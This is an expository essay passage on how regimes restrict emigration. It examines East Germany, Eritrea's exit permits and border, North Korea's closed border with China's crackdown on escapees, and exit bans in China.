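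Local evidence supports that limit, since places that had lost more people during the 1980s tended to have smaller protests in 1989. Hirschman's original theory therefore seems right about the slow loss of people from a town, and his revision seems right about a sudden national crisis. Publicity probably explains part of the difference. The whole country could watch people leave in 1989, while those who left in 1984 had gone "secretly, softly and silently", as one Protestant bishop complained.

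Pfaff suggests more broadly that people under a tightly controlled regime need a trigger from outside the political system, such as mass exit, before they will rise up, but the East German case alone cannot establish this. Czechoslovakia's communist government fell within weeks of the fall of the Berlin Wall without a comparable flight of its own citizens, although events in East Germany may have been the trigger.

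East Germany was also unusually vulnerable to emigration. West Germany, which was larger and richer, offered East Germans a passport, and without a closed border it was hard to justify a second German state. Poland and Hungary could let their people travel and still survive as countries. East Germany joined West Germany on 3 October 1990, less than eleven months after the Wall opened.

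## Eritrea: harsh penalties, bribed officers and mass flight

Eritrea's exit laws are about as strict as East Germany's were, but they have been much less successful at keeping people in. The country, in the Horn of Africa, won a thirty-year war of independence against Ethiopia in 1991, and Isaias Afwerki has ruled it since without ever facing a popular vote. Mohamed Babiker, the UN Human Rights Council's independent expert on Eritrea, reported in *Situation of human rights in Eritrea* (2026) that more than 679,000 Eritreans were refugees or asylum seekers by December 2025.

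### National service

Most people who flee are trying to escape national service. By law, men and women aged 18 to 40 must serve for 18 months, including six months of military training. But the government declared a state of emergency in 1998, when a border war with Ethiopia began, and has kept people in service indefinitely ever since. Some are soldiers, while others teach, work in ministries or do manual labour for very little pay. The UK Home Office's *Country policy and information note* (2025) gives an estimate of 300,000 to 400,000 conscripts in 2019, and in extreme cases people have served for 30 years.

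Pupils must spend their last school year at a military camp, and fewer than a third stay in school that long. Soldiers search for the others in street round-ups. In 2016 the UN Commission of Inquiry on Eritrea concluded that officials had committed crimes against humanity since 1991, including enslavement.

The government used to cite the threat from Ethiopia to justify all this. The two countries made peace in 2018, but a year later Eritrea was still forcing thousands of students and teachers into indefinite service, according to Africanews' *Eritrea's military service still repressive despite peace deal* (2019). Relations with Ethiopia have since worsened again, and Babiker received reports of new round-ups in July, August and December 2025.

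### Who may leave

Under a 1992 law, nobody may leave without a travel document, an exit permit and a health certificate. The land crossings are closed, so people can leave legally only by air. Officials usually refuse permits to men under 40, even those who have finished national service, and to women under 30. A British tribunal found in 2016 that they also refuse most children over five, because the government thinks it has lost too many young people. Older women, people who need medical treatment abroad and those with connections have a better chance, and some applicants pay a bribe.

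The state also uses families to make sure travellers return. Some travellers must name a guarantor who will owe a large sum if they stay away. One man told the UN Commission of Inquiry that he had left with a valid permit, but that the authorities arrested his guarantor a month later. He sent copies of his papers, but they refused to accept them. He then sent 100,000 nakfa, about $6,600 at the official rate.

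Even applying for an exit permit can be dangerous. Households get coupons for cheap food, and to renew them they must account for every family member. When one mother applied for a permit, the local office checked her household's records and found that her son had fled, and she went to prison.

### Bullets, prison and punished relatives

In 2004 the government announced that soldiers would shoot to kill people who tried to cross the border, and former guards told the UN investigators that they had received such orders. One officer asked at a meeting whether soldiers could do anything other than shoot. Other officers woke him that night and detained him.

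The order may have become milder later. The UN Commission of Inquiry heard that guards now had to fire a warning shot and then aim below the knee, but people who left in 2014 and early 2015 gave conflicting accounts. One said nobody was afraid any more because soldiers would not dare to shoot, while others had been shot at. Soldiers reportedly killed 13 of about 16 children who tried to leave in September 2014. Nobody knows the total number of deaths. Eritrea did not let the investigators in, so they relied heavily on interviews with people who had left the country.

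People caught fleeing before 2010 typically spent two to seven years in detention, but for conscripts and men of draft age this later fell to between six months and two years. The investigators suggest that the army was short of men and wanted them back. A state that closes its border to keep conscripts also has a reason not to kill them. On release, prisoners usually had to sign a paper accepting execution if they tried to leave again, but the investigators documented only one execution of a person caught fleeing, in 2004.

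Eritrea also punishes the relatives of people who desert or flee. An officer who used to round up deserters, quoted in Human Rights Watch's *Eritrea* (2009), said that when somebody crossed the border, the family had to pay 50,000 nakfa (about $3,300) or face prison. If the deserter was hiding inside Eritrea, the authorities jailed a relative for a while, and the deserter often came back. The threat works better on people in hiding, who can free their relatives by giving themselves up, than on people already abroad. For those abroad, the fine is an extra cost of leaving, which a relative earning a foreign wage may be able to pay.

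These punishments became harsher in 2022, when Eritrea was fighting in Ethiopia's Tigray region and needed more soldiers. Officials evicted whole families, confiscated livestock, stopped people harvesting their crops and threatened neighbours who took them in. Babiker reports that during the 2025 round-ups, some young men came out of hiding solely to free their relatives. The government was still punishing evaders' families in June 2026, according to Human Rights Watch's *Eritrea* (2026).

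Two representatives of Eritrea's foreign ministry told Belgian researchers in 2025 that "almost everyone" had evaded service and that the state took no action against them.

### How many have left

The share of the population that has fled is uncertain because nobody knows how many people live in Eritrea. The UK Home Office uses an American estimate of 6.4 million, which puts refugees and asylum seekers at 11% of the population. Human Rights Watch's *World Report 2026; Eritrea* (2026) gives roughly 18%, based on a population of 3.8 million and a slightly older count of 660,000 refugees. With the UN's population estimate of 3.5 million, the figure would be 19%.

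These percentages all seem to compare the number of people who fled with the number who stayed. Refugees make up 10% to 16% of the two groups combined. The refugee count leaves out emigrants who have become citizens elsewhere, but it probably includes children born in exile.

At the height of the exodus, around 2014 and 2015, the UN estimated that up to 5,000 people were leaving Eritrea each month. At that rate the country was losing between 1% and 2% of its people a year. East Germany lost a little over 1% in 1960, the last full year before the Wall. Eritreans were leaving at a similar or higher rate, even though they had to cross a closed border where soldiers might shoot them.

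### A long border and reluctant guards

Eritrea's land border is more than 1,800 kilometres long, longer than the border between the two Germanys, but it has nothing like the East German fortifications. UN investigators described it as relatively porous and unfenced. Local people knew the safe paths and where the guards stood, and some crossed back and forth regularly.

Most of the guards are conscripts on rotation, with no special training in border control. One described a unit of ten in which eight stayed in one place while two patrolled nearby. The guards are serving the same indefinite term that other people are fleeing. A posting to the frontier may be their best chance to escape, and many take it. East Germany kept its guards from leaving by selecting them carefully and making partners watch each other. Eritrea would struggle to copy this because its army conscripts almost everyone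 and is short of men.

Eritrea tries to stop people before they reach the frontier by requiring travel permits and running checkpoints, as East Germany did with its restricted zone. Permits for border areas are hard to get, but people told the investigators they had bought one or borrowed a friend's. A conscript recalled travelling by bus in 2010 without a valid permit. He sat at the back because the soldier at the checkpoint looked only at the papers of the passengers in front.

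People from the capital, Asmara, often hire smugglers. Before 2010 a guide to the border cost up to 1,000 nakfa, but by about 2015 people were paying between 10,000 and 120,000. Inflation and the bribes that smugglers have to pay may each explain part of the increase.

### The evidence against the officers

In July 2011 the UN Monitoring Group on Somalia and Eritrea (2011), a panel of experts working for the Security Council, reported that people-smuggling was too widespread to happen without help from officials, especially army officers near the western border. The officers involved charged about $3,000 a person. The panel named the general commanding that zone as a central figure. A year later Bryden, Deisser and colleagues (2012) repeated the accusation in *Letter dated 27 June 2012 from the members of the Monitoring Group* and added that the networks also smuggled weapons in the same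 vehicles.

There is good evidence that soldiers and some officers take money to let people out. Escapees interviewed separately described paying them, and one said he bribed soldiers to help him cross the border in January 2013. The government seems to have believed this too, since in 2007 it reportedly executed several members of the army, including a captain, on suspicion of smuggling.

The case against the general is weaker. The $3,000 figure came from former Eritrean military officials and human rights activists, and another witness said he had spent years smuggling people for the general. Such people are well placed to know, but many exiles have reasons to damage the government, and their accounts have not been tested at trial. Eritrea sent the Security Council formal replies to both reports, beginning with the Government of Eritrea's *Letter dated 20 October 2011 from the Permanent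 Representative of Eritrea* (2011).

It is even weaker evidence that the leadership approved of the trade. The executions of 2007 suggest that the leadership did not, at least then, unless the men were executed for failing to share their profits. But officers did not need approval from above to undermine the border. Like North Korean guards on the Chinese border, they could make far more from a bribe than from their pay. An officer who can issue a travel permit, wave a car through a checkpoint and tell a patrol to look elsewhere can get a client past several barriers at once.

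### The open border of 2018

On 11 September 2018, two months after making peace, Eritrea and Ethiopia opened border crossings that had been shut for twenty years. At first Eritreans could walk through without a passport or an exit permit. According to the UN refugee agency, the number of Eritrean refugees arriving in Ethiopia rose from about 50 a day to almost 400. Eritrea began closing the crossings again in December and had shut them all by the spring of 2019, without giving a reason. People kept leaving by the old, illegal routes.

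The sevenfold rise suggests that even this porous border had kept many people from leaving. Many of the new arrivals were women and children joining relatives, who could hardly have walked through the hills at night past armed soldiers. Some of the increase came from a backlog, however, so arrivals might have fallen if the crossings had stayed open.

Ethiopia has since become a less safe refuge. It has not let newly arrived Eritreans apply for asylum since 2021, and Amnesty International reported that Ethiopia deported more than 600 Eritreans between December 2024 and February 2025. Ethiopian police have rounded up refugees who lack papers, and detainees have had to pay between $200 and $3,000 to be released. Egypt and Turkey have also forced Eritreans to return. Eritrea typically detains and interrogates those sent back, and many of their families hear nothing more of them.

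### Taxing the people who left

Eritrea asks its citizens abroad to pay 2% of their income, usually called the diaspora tax. The government describes it as a contribution to rebuilding the country. Its embassies enforce the tax by refusing passports, birth certificates or school records to people who have not paid, and families may need proof of payment to bury a relative in Eritrea. Embassy staff have wide discretion over the amount and have collected the tax even from people living on benefits. Somebody who has never paid may owe years of arrears.

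People who left illegally must also sign a form saying they regret not completing their national service and are "ready to accept appropriate punishment in due course". The form does not specify the punishment.

In return, emigrants can get "diaspora status" after about three years abroad. This lets them visit Eritrea for a limited time without being called up and leave again without an exit permit. In 2017 the foreign ministry said Eritreans living abroad made about 95,000 visits a year. A deserter who has fled, paid and apologised can therefore have more freedom to leave Eritrea than somebody who stayed and served. However, the authorities have arrested some people who had diaspora status.

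The tax reduces what the government loses when people flee, since a conscript on almost no pay may become a taxpayer with a European wage. The government probably still tries to keep people in, and taxes those who get out because it failed to stop them. It has shot at and jailed people for trying to flee, and it refuses exit permits to the young workers who would earn the most abroad.

The Eritrean government also tries to stop emigrants from organising against it. Babiker describes informers in exile communities, threats against activists, and organised groups linked to the government that have been involved in assaults in Germany. Relatives at home may be detained or lose their house because of what an emigrant does abroad. Many emigrants therefore keep quiet, which weakens two of the benefits of exit: testimony abroad and pressure on the ruler.

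Host governments have sometimes strengthened this hold by sending refugees to the Eritrean embassy for documents. In October 2022 Germany's Federal Administrative Court ruled that Eritreans with a form of protection similar to asylum do not have to get a passport from the embassy if that means signing the regret form. Switzerland's highest court reached a similar conclusion about residence papers in October 2025. But in 2026 Babiker was still hearing that German authorities had not applied the German ruling widely.

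## North Korea: from a bribable border to an almost closed one

For about two decades North Korea had much the same problem as Eritrea. Leaving without permission was punishable by death, but the border guards were badly paid and many would let people cross for a bribe. More than 2,900 North Koreans reached South Korea in 2009. In the first half of 2026 only 63 did, and most of them had probably left North Korea years earlier.

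### How people left after the famine

In the 1990s the state ration system collapsed, famine followed, and people in the north-east began crossing into China for food and work. Hardly anyone went south, because the border with South Korea is one of the most heavily guarded in the world. The border with China is about 1,370 kilometres long and mostly follows the Yalu and Tumen rivers. People can wade across parts of the Tumen when the water is low, and a narrow stretch of the Yalu freezes in winter.

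Most of those who left lived near the border. South Korea's official count, the Ministry of Unification's *Number of North Korean Defectors Entering South Korea*, shows that 76% of arrivals came from two border provinces, North Hamgyong and Ryanggang, and fewer than 3% from the capital, Pyongyang. About 72% of all arrivals were women. The state makes men and unmarried women report to assigned workplaces, but married women can stay away. Many of them traded in the markets, which probably brought them into contact with smugglers. Brokers could also sell women in China as wives.

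A typical escape began with a relative who had already left. An escapee interviewed in Al Jazeera's *North Korean defector* (2018) explained that the relative gave a broker a code word, so the person still in North Korea would know who had sent him. People who lived far from the border needed a travel permit to take the train, so the broker bribed the railway officials. At the river, he might pay the border patrol to tell him when their shifts changed. The client then swam across or got into a small boat, which helpers on the Chinese side pulled across with a string.

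Some brokers rescued people, some exploited them, and many did both. Kook's *I Want to Be Trafficked so I Can Migrate!* (2018) draws on interviews with forty escapees involved in these networks and describes a continuum from rescue to trafficking. As the title suggests, some women accepted being sold in order to get out. Human Rights Watch's *Beijing-Pyongyang Thaw Leaves North Koreans No Escape* (2026) describes a mother who sold herself into a marriage in China to pay for her son's escape. He reached South Korea, but the Chinese authorities detained her, and more than a year later he still did not know what had happened to her.

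China treats North Koreans as illegal economic migrants and sends them back under a 1986 border agreement, so those who stayed had to hide, and nobody knows how many did. An American demographer estimated that by about 2009 the number had fallen to almost a tenth of its late-1990s level, though a press report in NK Econ Watch's *2009 defection summary* (2010) calls the estimate controversial.

To be safe, escapees had to cross China and reach a country that would not send them back. Chae Yoon-seo, whose story appears in AFP's *En Corée du Nord, un effondrement des défections vers le Sud* (2026), swam a river into China one night in 2019 with a broker's help. She then travelled through Laos, Vietnam and Thailand before flying to South Korea, which accepts North Koreans as citizens much as West Germany accepted East Germans.

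Many people who reached South Korea sent money home through the same networks. Boadella Prunell's doctoral thesis describes how the groups that carried money, messages and goods into North Korea also helped people leave, and became part of the border economy. Someone working in Seoul could therefore pay for a sister's escape, and the sister could then help pay for a cousin's. In Hyesan, a border city on the Yalu, people used to say that almost everyone had a relative in the South.

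### The price of a crossing

Rights groups quoted in Radio Free Asia's *Cost of North Korea Defection Soars Amid Tighter Restrictions* said crossing the river cost as little as $45 in the early 2000s. The price was $1,780 to $3,500 just before 2012, usually $8,900 by the end of 2016, and $13,000 on average in 2017. The Migration Policy Institute reports prices of up to $16,000 in 2018 and says they rose further after the pandemic.

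Kim Jong Un, who became leader in December 2011, made it far more dangerous to take a bribe. Activists described a policy of executing officials involved in escapes. By 2017, brokers who paid the guards also needed a contact in the secret police.

Some of the same activists admitted that they could not tell whether fewer people wanted to leave. Lower demand was probably not the main cause of the drop in arrivals, because if guards had stayed equally willing, brokers would have had some reason to charge less. Instead, prices rose several times over while arrivals halved, which is more consistent with a shortage of guards willing to take the risk.

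The government also sent more troops to the border between 2010 and 2013 and rotated them often to prevent local ties, according to The Korea Times (2014). State media began to feature people who had returned from the South disappointed. Radio Free Asia's *North Korean authorities offer rewards for informing on defectors, smugglers* reports that China put up miles of barbed wire along the Tumen in 2013. One former trader recalled that soldiers began refusing bribes in about 2013 that they would once have taken.

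Arrivals in the South fell from 2,706 in 2011 to 1,502 in 2012, then stayed between 1,000 and about 1,500 a year until 2019. So the border had become harder to cross, but people with enough money and the right connections could still get through.

The border barriers of that period were flimsy. A former soldier told Human Rights Watch that his unit was once ordered to build a concrete wall but had no cement. The men set pieces of tree trunk upright, painted them with watered-down cement and reported that they had finished. A woman who lived near the border until the late 2010s said some of the wire fences would fall over if she pushed them.

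### The closure of 2020

In January 2020 North Korea became the first country to close its borders completely because of Covid-19. In August the police announced a buffer zone one to two kilometres deep along the northern border, and guards received orders to "unconditionally shoot" any person or wild animal that entered it without permission. The stated reason was that the virus could travel through the air and on objects. The government declared victory over the disease in August 2022, but the shoot order was still in force in January 2024.

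Journalists with sources inside the country reported that soldiers killed 14 people in the border provinces between September 2020 and July 2022. Outsiders cannot check the number, and some of the dead may have been smuggling goods. There are also unconfirmed reports of landmines.

The government then had to make sure the guards obeyed. It reportedly sent more than 2,000 soldiers from the Storm Corps, an elite unit, to patrol the border and watch the regular guards. These soldiers came from inland, so they had no long-standing arrangements with local smugglers. East Germany dealt with the same problem by posting guards away from home and pairing them with men they did not know.

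Punishments for helping smugglers were severe. A guard in Hyesan reportedly received three years of forced labour for helping a trader move two boxes of cigarettes. A new quarantine law set penalties up to death for people who failed to seal the border, and even fishing or washing clothes in a river could count as an offence. One former trader heard from a relative near the border that a soldier would disappear if the authorities learned he had let even a bag of wheat be smuggled in from China.

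It also became harder to reach the border. North Koreans have always needed a permit to travel between provinces, but before 2020 they could often travel without one. A former trader said she used to hand train inspectors her identity card with money or cigarettes hidden underneath. During the pandemic the authorities required more signatures for each permit and set up more checkpoints. In late 2021 the research director of Daily NK, a Seoul news site with sources inside North Korea, said a truck journey that used to take three hours now took seven or eight. Officials dropped some of the extra permit rules in September 2022.

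Bribery survived elsewhere in the country. According to the UN human rights office's *Situation of human rights in the Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2025), almost all the former senior officials its staff interviewed admitted that taking bribes was unavoidable because their pay was so low. The office concludes that less corruption would leave North Koreans with fewer ways to travel, find work or avoid harsh punishment. Border guards who refuse bribes likewise make it harder to leave the country.

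The closure also damaged the system that paid for escapes. In 2019, brokers took about 30% of the money sent to families. By 2021 they took 50%, and by late 2022 only about one in ten of the money brokers in South Korea could still get any money through. The Washington Times (2025) reported a commission of around 40%, so the networks have recovered a little.

### What the satellite images show

In 2024 Human Rights Watch published *A Sense of Terror Stronger than a Bullet*, the most detailed study of the new border. The organisation's researchers examined satellite images of six areas covering 321 kilometres of the border, just under a quarter of its length. They counted the fences, guard posts, watchtowers and garrisons visible in images from March to November 2019 and in images from February 2022 to April 2023. They also checked the results against 83 photographs and eight videos taken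 near the border.

In 2019 fences covered 230 of the 321 kilometres of border studied. By 2023 they covered nearly all of it, and most of the gaps were at military or industrial sites with their own walls. Workers had built 482 kilometres of new fence, more than the length of the border, because much of it forms a second line behind the first. The two lines are between about ten metres and several kilometres apart, with farmland between them in places.

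| Area | Border studied (km) | Guard facilities in 2019 | Facilities added | Second fence (km) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sinuiju | 84 | 124 | 2,307 | 65 |
| Chunggang | 42 | 26 | 772 | 32 |
| Hyesan | 37 | 62 | 758 | 31 |
| Taehongdan | 74 | 51 | 1,087 | 66 |
| Hoeryong | 7 | 10 | 168 | 9 |
| Sonbong | 77 | 52 | 1,416 | 65 |

The number of guard facilities rose from 325 to 6,820. Nearly all of the new ones are small huts for one or two guards. Human Rights Watch reports an average of one facility every 110 metres, measured along 743 kilometres of fencing. Along the border itself, the average is one every 47 metres.

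This density makes bribery harder. When watchtowers stood one to three kilometres apart, a broker might need to pay only the men on one shift. With huts every 50 metres, several guards may see the same crossing. Suppose half the guards would take a bribe and four can see the chosen spot. If each decides independently, the chance that all four will agree is one in sixteen, and the broker risks arrest each time he asks.

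However, the images cannot show how many guard posts are staffed. Keeping one person in each of the 6,506 posts around the clock, in three shifts, would take almost 20,000 people for this quarter of the border alone. East Germany's border troops had at most 50,000 men altogether. Some posts may be empty much of the time, though a person planning to cross would not know which.

The images also cannot show whether a fence is electrified or would fall over if pushed. Trees and steep slopes hide some structures. The researchers chose four of the six areas because people had used them for trade, transit or escape, so other stretches may have fewer defences. They added two remote areas to make the sample more representative. One of these, Chunggang, went from less than a quarter fenced to fully fenced, so the government probably did not strengthen only the well-known crossing points.

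People who know the border tend to talk more about fear than about fences. One woman told Human Rights Watch that her relative stayed because of a terror "much stronger than a bullet or a wire fence". The wire probably helps most by slowing people down while the guards, whom everybody expects to shoot, come after them.

### How many reach the South

The table shows arrivals in South Korea in selected years, using the Ministry of Unification's figures. The 2025 figure of 224 comes from The Korea Times' *224 N. Korean defectors enter S. Korea in 2025* (2026), but the ministry's table now lists 223.

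| Year | Arrivals | Women |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 2,914 | 77% |
| 2011 | 2,706 | 71% |
| 2012 | 1,502 | 73% |
| 2015 | 1,275 | 80% |
| 2019 | 1,047 | 81% |
| 2020 | 229 | 69% |
| 2021 | 63 | 37% |
| 2022 | 67 | 48% |
| 2023 | 196 | 84% |
| 2024 | 236 | 89% |
| 2025 | 224 | 88% |
| 2026 (first half) | 63 | 94% |

The figure for the first half of 2026 was more than a third lower than a year earlier, according to AFP.

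These figures leave out people who died, people the police caught and people who stayed in China, so they do not measure escape attempts or even successful crossings of the North Korean border. They also lag behind the crossings. In The Asia Business Daily's *38 North Korean Defectors Entered in Q1 This Year* (2025), the ministry says that direct arrivals are rare and that most people spend several years abroad first. Song's *Fewer North Korean defectors arrived in Seoul last year* reports that only a handful of the 2025 arrivals came straight from North Korea.

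The share of women suggests where the arrivals had been living. Most of the North Koreans hiding in China are probably women, many of them in forced marriages. In 2021, when pandemic rules made it very hard to cross China without papers, men outnumbered women among the few who arrived. Once travel became easier, the women's share rose to more than 80%, and in the first half of 2026 only four of the 63 arrivals were men. A total of 224 a year therefore reflects how many people can get out of China more than how many can get into it.

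The best evidence about river crossings comes from brokers and from relatives in the South. People in contact with the smuggling networks told Human Rights Watch that from mid-2020 to September 2023 it was almost impossible to help anyone into China. Chae told AFP in 2026 that, as far as she knew, nobody could bring family members directly out of North Korea.

Human Rights Watch (2025) says that the UN report confirmed many of its findings. This agreement is slightly weaker evidence than it seems because the two organisations used similar sources. Neither could work inside North Korea, so both relied heavily on interviews with people who had left, and both used South Korean arrival figures as evidence that fewer people were crossing.

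### China's part

An escapee who crosses the river still has to avoid the Chinese police. The strongest evidence of what the police do is *'Fishing net'* (Park and Baptista, 2024), a Reuters investigation based on more than 100 public government documents and interviews with a dozen people.

One of the documents was the 2024 budget of the border police in Jilin, a province next to North Korea. Its goals for 18 police stations and teams included dealing with at least ten undocumented foreigners and taking no more than 30 days over each deportation. The scoring system gave ten points for a repatriation rate of 95%. The budgets for 2022 and 2023 had no such quotas. The police also planned to spend 22.3 million yuan, about $3 million, on new patrol boats.

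Other documents covered equipment and buildings. In March 2024 the Jilin border police ordered a system to scan vehicles with penetrating rays and recognise faces at two crossings in Changbai, opposite Hyesan. Hundreds of facial-recognition cameras have gone up along the border. China finished a deportation centre in the border town of Tumen in 2023 and began another in Dandong. Jobs at the Tumen centre were advertised to Korean-speaking graduates.

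The documents do not name North Koreans as the target. But the reporters found little sign of similar measures on China's other borders, apart from the one with Myanmar, and it is hard to see whom else the Korean speakers would question. China's foreign ministry called the report "completely not factual" without saying what was wrong with it.

The evidence for some of the other measures comes from interviews rather than documents. Four escapees and two missionaries told Reuters that police were monitoring North Koreans' social media accounts and collecting their fingerprints, voice recordings and facial data. Shin Ju-ye, who had lived in China since the 1990s, said village officials told North Koreans to register. Many of her friends did, and later told her they were caught in a fishing net. She refused, crossed into Vietnam using private cars, and reached South Korea in 2023.

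Stephen Kim, a missionary, estimated that more than 90% of the North Koreans in China had registered. He based this on contact with about 2,000 people, a large but non-random sample. People in touch with a missionary may differ from those hiding from everybody.

Reports from 2025 and 2026 of AI alarms along the border are weaker evidence, because each rests on a single unnamed source. The same is true of a Daily NK report that when a North Korean goes missing, Chinese police now question everyone that person knew. That report is plausible, and the method it describes needs no advanced technology.

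It is also hard to tell how many people the cameras have caught. Seo Jae-pyoung, who heads an escapees' association in Seoul, believes that surveillance software helped police find a group of five or six people and their broker near the city of Dalian. AsiaNews' *Beijing using facial recognition to track down North Korean refugees* reports his view but says it is difficult to know for sure. The cameras clearly make ordinary travel frightening. Escapees now avoid trains and buses, so they have to trust drivers.

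The police can also bribe drivers to turn in their passengers. Crossing Borders' *North Korean Defectors Sold Out for Profit in China*, from a charity that helps escapees, describes two people whose driver took their money and then reported them for a reward. The police waited until the pair had changed cars in Hunan, far south of the North Korean border, then arrested them and the second driver.

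### Forced returns

Human Rights Watch counts at least 406 people whom China has forcibly returned to North Korea since 2024, and at least 1,076 since 2020. The count covers more than captured escapees. The 406 include 212 trafficked women detained in southern China and 108 workers whom North Korea had sent abroad and who had protested over unpaid wages.

The 406 cases come from one network, run by a person using the pseudonym Stephen Kim, who is apparently the missionary Reuters quoted. Human Rights Watch verified many of the cases and has found the network reliable in the past, but Kim's figures on forced returns and on police registration should not be treated as independent evidence. Human Rights Watch and Reuters both report about 60 forced returns in April 2024, while Coffey's *The Plight of North Korean Refugees in China* cites rights groups that put the number at 260.

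China does not return everybody. It sent some women who were pregnant or had children back to the Chinese men who had bought them. These women went back to forced marriages but avoided punishment in North Korea. According to OHCHR, people returned to North Korea over the past decade have suffered torture, sexual violence and enforced disappearance. Since 2020, anyone judged to have intended to defect has faced at least five years in prison.

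China has its own reasons for helping. Roberta Cohen, a former American official, told Reuters that Beijing fears a large outflow could destabilise North Korea and lead to reunification under the South. Control over the escapees' fate also gives China something to bargain with. One South Korean professor thought North Korea had probably asked for help, but Reuters could not establish whether it had.

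### What caused the collapse

The fall in arrivals began too early for the new Chinese equipment to explain it. Arrivals fell 78% in 2020 and reached their lowest point in 2021. The Chinese measures took effect after the pandemic began and intensified from 2023. The Jilin quotas first appeared in 2024, when arrivals were already rising again.

North Korea's new fences came too late to explain the sudden drop in arrivals in 2020. Less than a quarter of the border around Chunggang had a fence until June 2020, and the new defences near Hoeryong appear in images only after November. Since most arrivals had already spent years in China, the drop was probably due largely to pandemic restrictions in China and Southeast Asia, which stopped people who had already left North Korea from travelling further.

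After those restrictions ended, arrivals recovered to less than a quarter of the 2019 level, which suggests that the restrictions were not the only cause of the fall. Fewer people had entered China since early 2020 because North Korea had closed its side of the border with soldiers, huts and wire, so fewer were waiting in China to move on.

Chinese policing probably held back the recovery. The Transitional Justice Working Group, a Seoul organisation that monitors deportations, told Reuters in 2024 that Chinese police had arrested about 70% of those who tried to reach South Korea in the previous two years, up from about 20%. If that is right, the share who avoided arrest fell from about 80% to 30%, which would reduce arrivals by more than 60% if the same number of people set out. But the organisation can only count attempts it hears about, and it cannot separate the effect of cameras from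 the effects of quotas, identity checks and rewards.

The renewed fall in 2026 could mean that the Chinese police have become more effective, or that few of the people still in China are willing to try to leave. The arrival figures are consistent with either explanation.

North Korea itself has relied mainly on old methods. It has installed some cameras, but it has also laid strips of sand that show footprints, much as the Soviet Union used raked earth. Andrei Lankov, a historian of North Korea in Seoul, told AFP that the country had built a "Soviet-type" border. The border differs from that of the 2000s mainly because it has many more guards, and they are much more afraid of being caught taking bribes.

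### Who still gets out

Because the river is nearly closed, a few people have left by sea. Gyuri Kang escaped by boat in 2023 with her mother and aunt. She had watched South Korean TV dramas smuggled in on USB sticks and found them more believable than state propaganda. The sea has no fence, but hardly anyone has a boat that can reach the South, and the authorities decide who may fish.

Others end up in South Korea by accident. In November 2026 the South Korean navy found a North Korean fishing boat drifting near the island of Ulleungdo with seven people aboard. According to *S. Korea repatriates 6 rescued North Korean fishing crew* (Jung, 2026), officials and the UN Command interviewed the crew individually about what they wanted. Six sailed home on 27 November, 24 days after the rescue, and one asked to stay. The six may have wanted to go back, or they may have had families there whom the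 state could punish, a threat that a private interview cannot remove.

North Koreans whom the state sends abroad to work have another chance to escape, as Soviet dancers and sailors did. The UN Security Council ordered countries to send these workers home by the end of 2019, but OHCHR reports that some still go abroad, reportedly registered as students. Escaping this way is risky, and China detained one man working as a computer hacker for trying to escape in early 2024 and returned him to North Korea a year later.

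### What outsiders can still learn

Escapees are the main source of information about North Korea, the historian Fyodor Tertitskiy told AFP. South Korean intelligence officers and academic researchers interview them. When more than a thousand people arrived each year, a researcher could ask dozens of recent witnesses from the same town about food prices or a particular prison, and notice when their stories disagreed. With a handful of direct arrivals a year, a researcher may have nobody to check a story against. A witness may also be easier to identify, which puts relatives at home in more danger.

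The other sources have also shrunk. The last foreign aid workers left by March 2021. Between 2020 and 2022, Daily NK's records of calls with people inside the country fell to about 30% of their December 2019 level, then recovered to 50–60% in the first nine months of 2023. Asia Press, a Japanese news agency, had worked with ten citizen journalists in North Korea but could reach only five by November 2021.

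Escapees were never a representative sample, since so many came from the two border provinces and so few from Pyongyang. The newest arrivals are also a poor source on recent conditions, because a woman who has spent eight years hiding in a Chinese village can describe the North Korea she left but knows little about what has happened there since the border closed. Researchers can still count the huts along the Tumen in satellite images, but they need witnesses to learn what happens to people caught between the two fences.

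## China and Russia: exit bans run from databases

China and Russia let most of their citizens travel but stop selected people at passport control, where officers check each traveller against a list of people who may not leave. Mainland residents crossed China's borders about 290 million times in 2024, counting both directions and trips to Hong Kong and Macau. Soviet citizens, by contrast, needed an official's approval before they could leave.

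### Whom China can stop

China's Exit and Entry Administration Law of 2012 bars several groups from leaving the country, including convicts who have not finished their sentences, suspects in criminal cases, people in unresolved civil cases if a court orders it, and anyone a central government department considers a possible danger to national security. Other laws and regulations can add further grounds.

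The rights organisation Safeguard Defenders counted about fifteen Chinese laws that provided for exit bans in its 2023 report *Trapped*, and many authorities can impose one. Tax offices can stop people who owe tax from leaving. Anti-corruption commissions can stop witnesses and relatives as well as the person under investigation. A 2023 revision of the counter-espionage law extended the state security agencies' powers.

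New regulations added further grounds for exit bans on 15 September 2026. ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026) reports that a citizen who commits crimes abroad that endanger national security may have to stay in China for six months to three years after returning. The authorities can also stop someone from leaving for breaking the rules on importing or exporting technology, if this endangers "industrial or technological security". The internet regulator said ordinary travellers had nothing to worry about, but not everyone believed it. A Beijing resident quoted in *Beijing further tightens exit-and-entry rules* (2026) said he had felt no panic until his social media filled with warnings about the date.

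The 2012 law requires the authority that imposes a ban to inform the border inspectors, but has no general requirement to inform the person banned. Many people find out only at the airport. The officer there may not know the reason for the ban, or may refuse to give it, so the traveller cannot tell which office to appeal to.

Some exit bans are meant to pressure someone other than the person banned. Chinese authorities stopped Victor and Cynthia Liu, American siblings who visited in 2018, from leaving for three years because they wanted the siblings' father, a fugitive banker, to return. The Soviet Union held relatives in a similar way but needed a closed border to do it, whereas China only had to enter the Lius' names in a database.

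### How many bans there are

China does not publish the number of people under exit bans. Safeguard Defenders estimated in 2023 that tens of thousands of people were under a ban at any one time, most of them Chinese. Reuters found that mentions of exit bans in the Supreme Court's database rose eightfold between 2016 and 2022. Most came from civil cases, such as disputes over debt. The increase suggests that bans have become more common, but courts do not publish every case, and bans imposed by the police or state security may never reach a court.

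The figures for foreigners are more precise but probably less complete, because they include only cases that became public. The researchers Chris Carr and Jack Wroldsen found 128 such cases between 1995 and 2019. In July 2025 it emerged that China had stopped two more Americans from leaving, a Wells Fargo banker and a US Commerce Department employee. China's foreign ministry said the banker was involved in a criminal case.

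By 2026 the government was also worried about losing technical knowledge. It had reportedly stopped senior AI engineers from travelling abroad before the September regulations, for fear that Western companies would hire them. East Germany stopped its doctors from leaving for much the same reason, but had to restrict nearly everybody else too.

### Passports and police data in Xinjiang

China has used much broader controls in Xinjiang, the north-western region where most Uyghurs live. In 2015 the authorities made passports easier to get, and many Uyghurs applied. The following year police across the region ordered residents to hand in their passports. Officials called this an annual review, but residents needed police permission to get a passport back, which in effect restored the exit permit. In one prefecture, applicants for travel documents also had to provide a DNA sample, fingerprints,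 a voice recording and a three-dimensional image of themselves.

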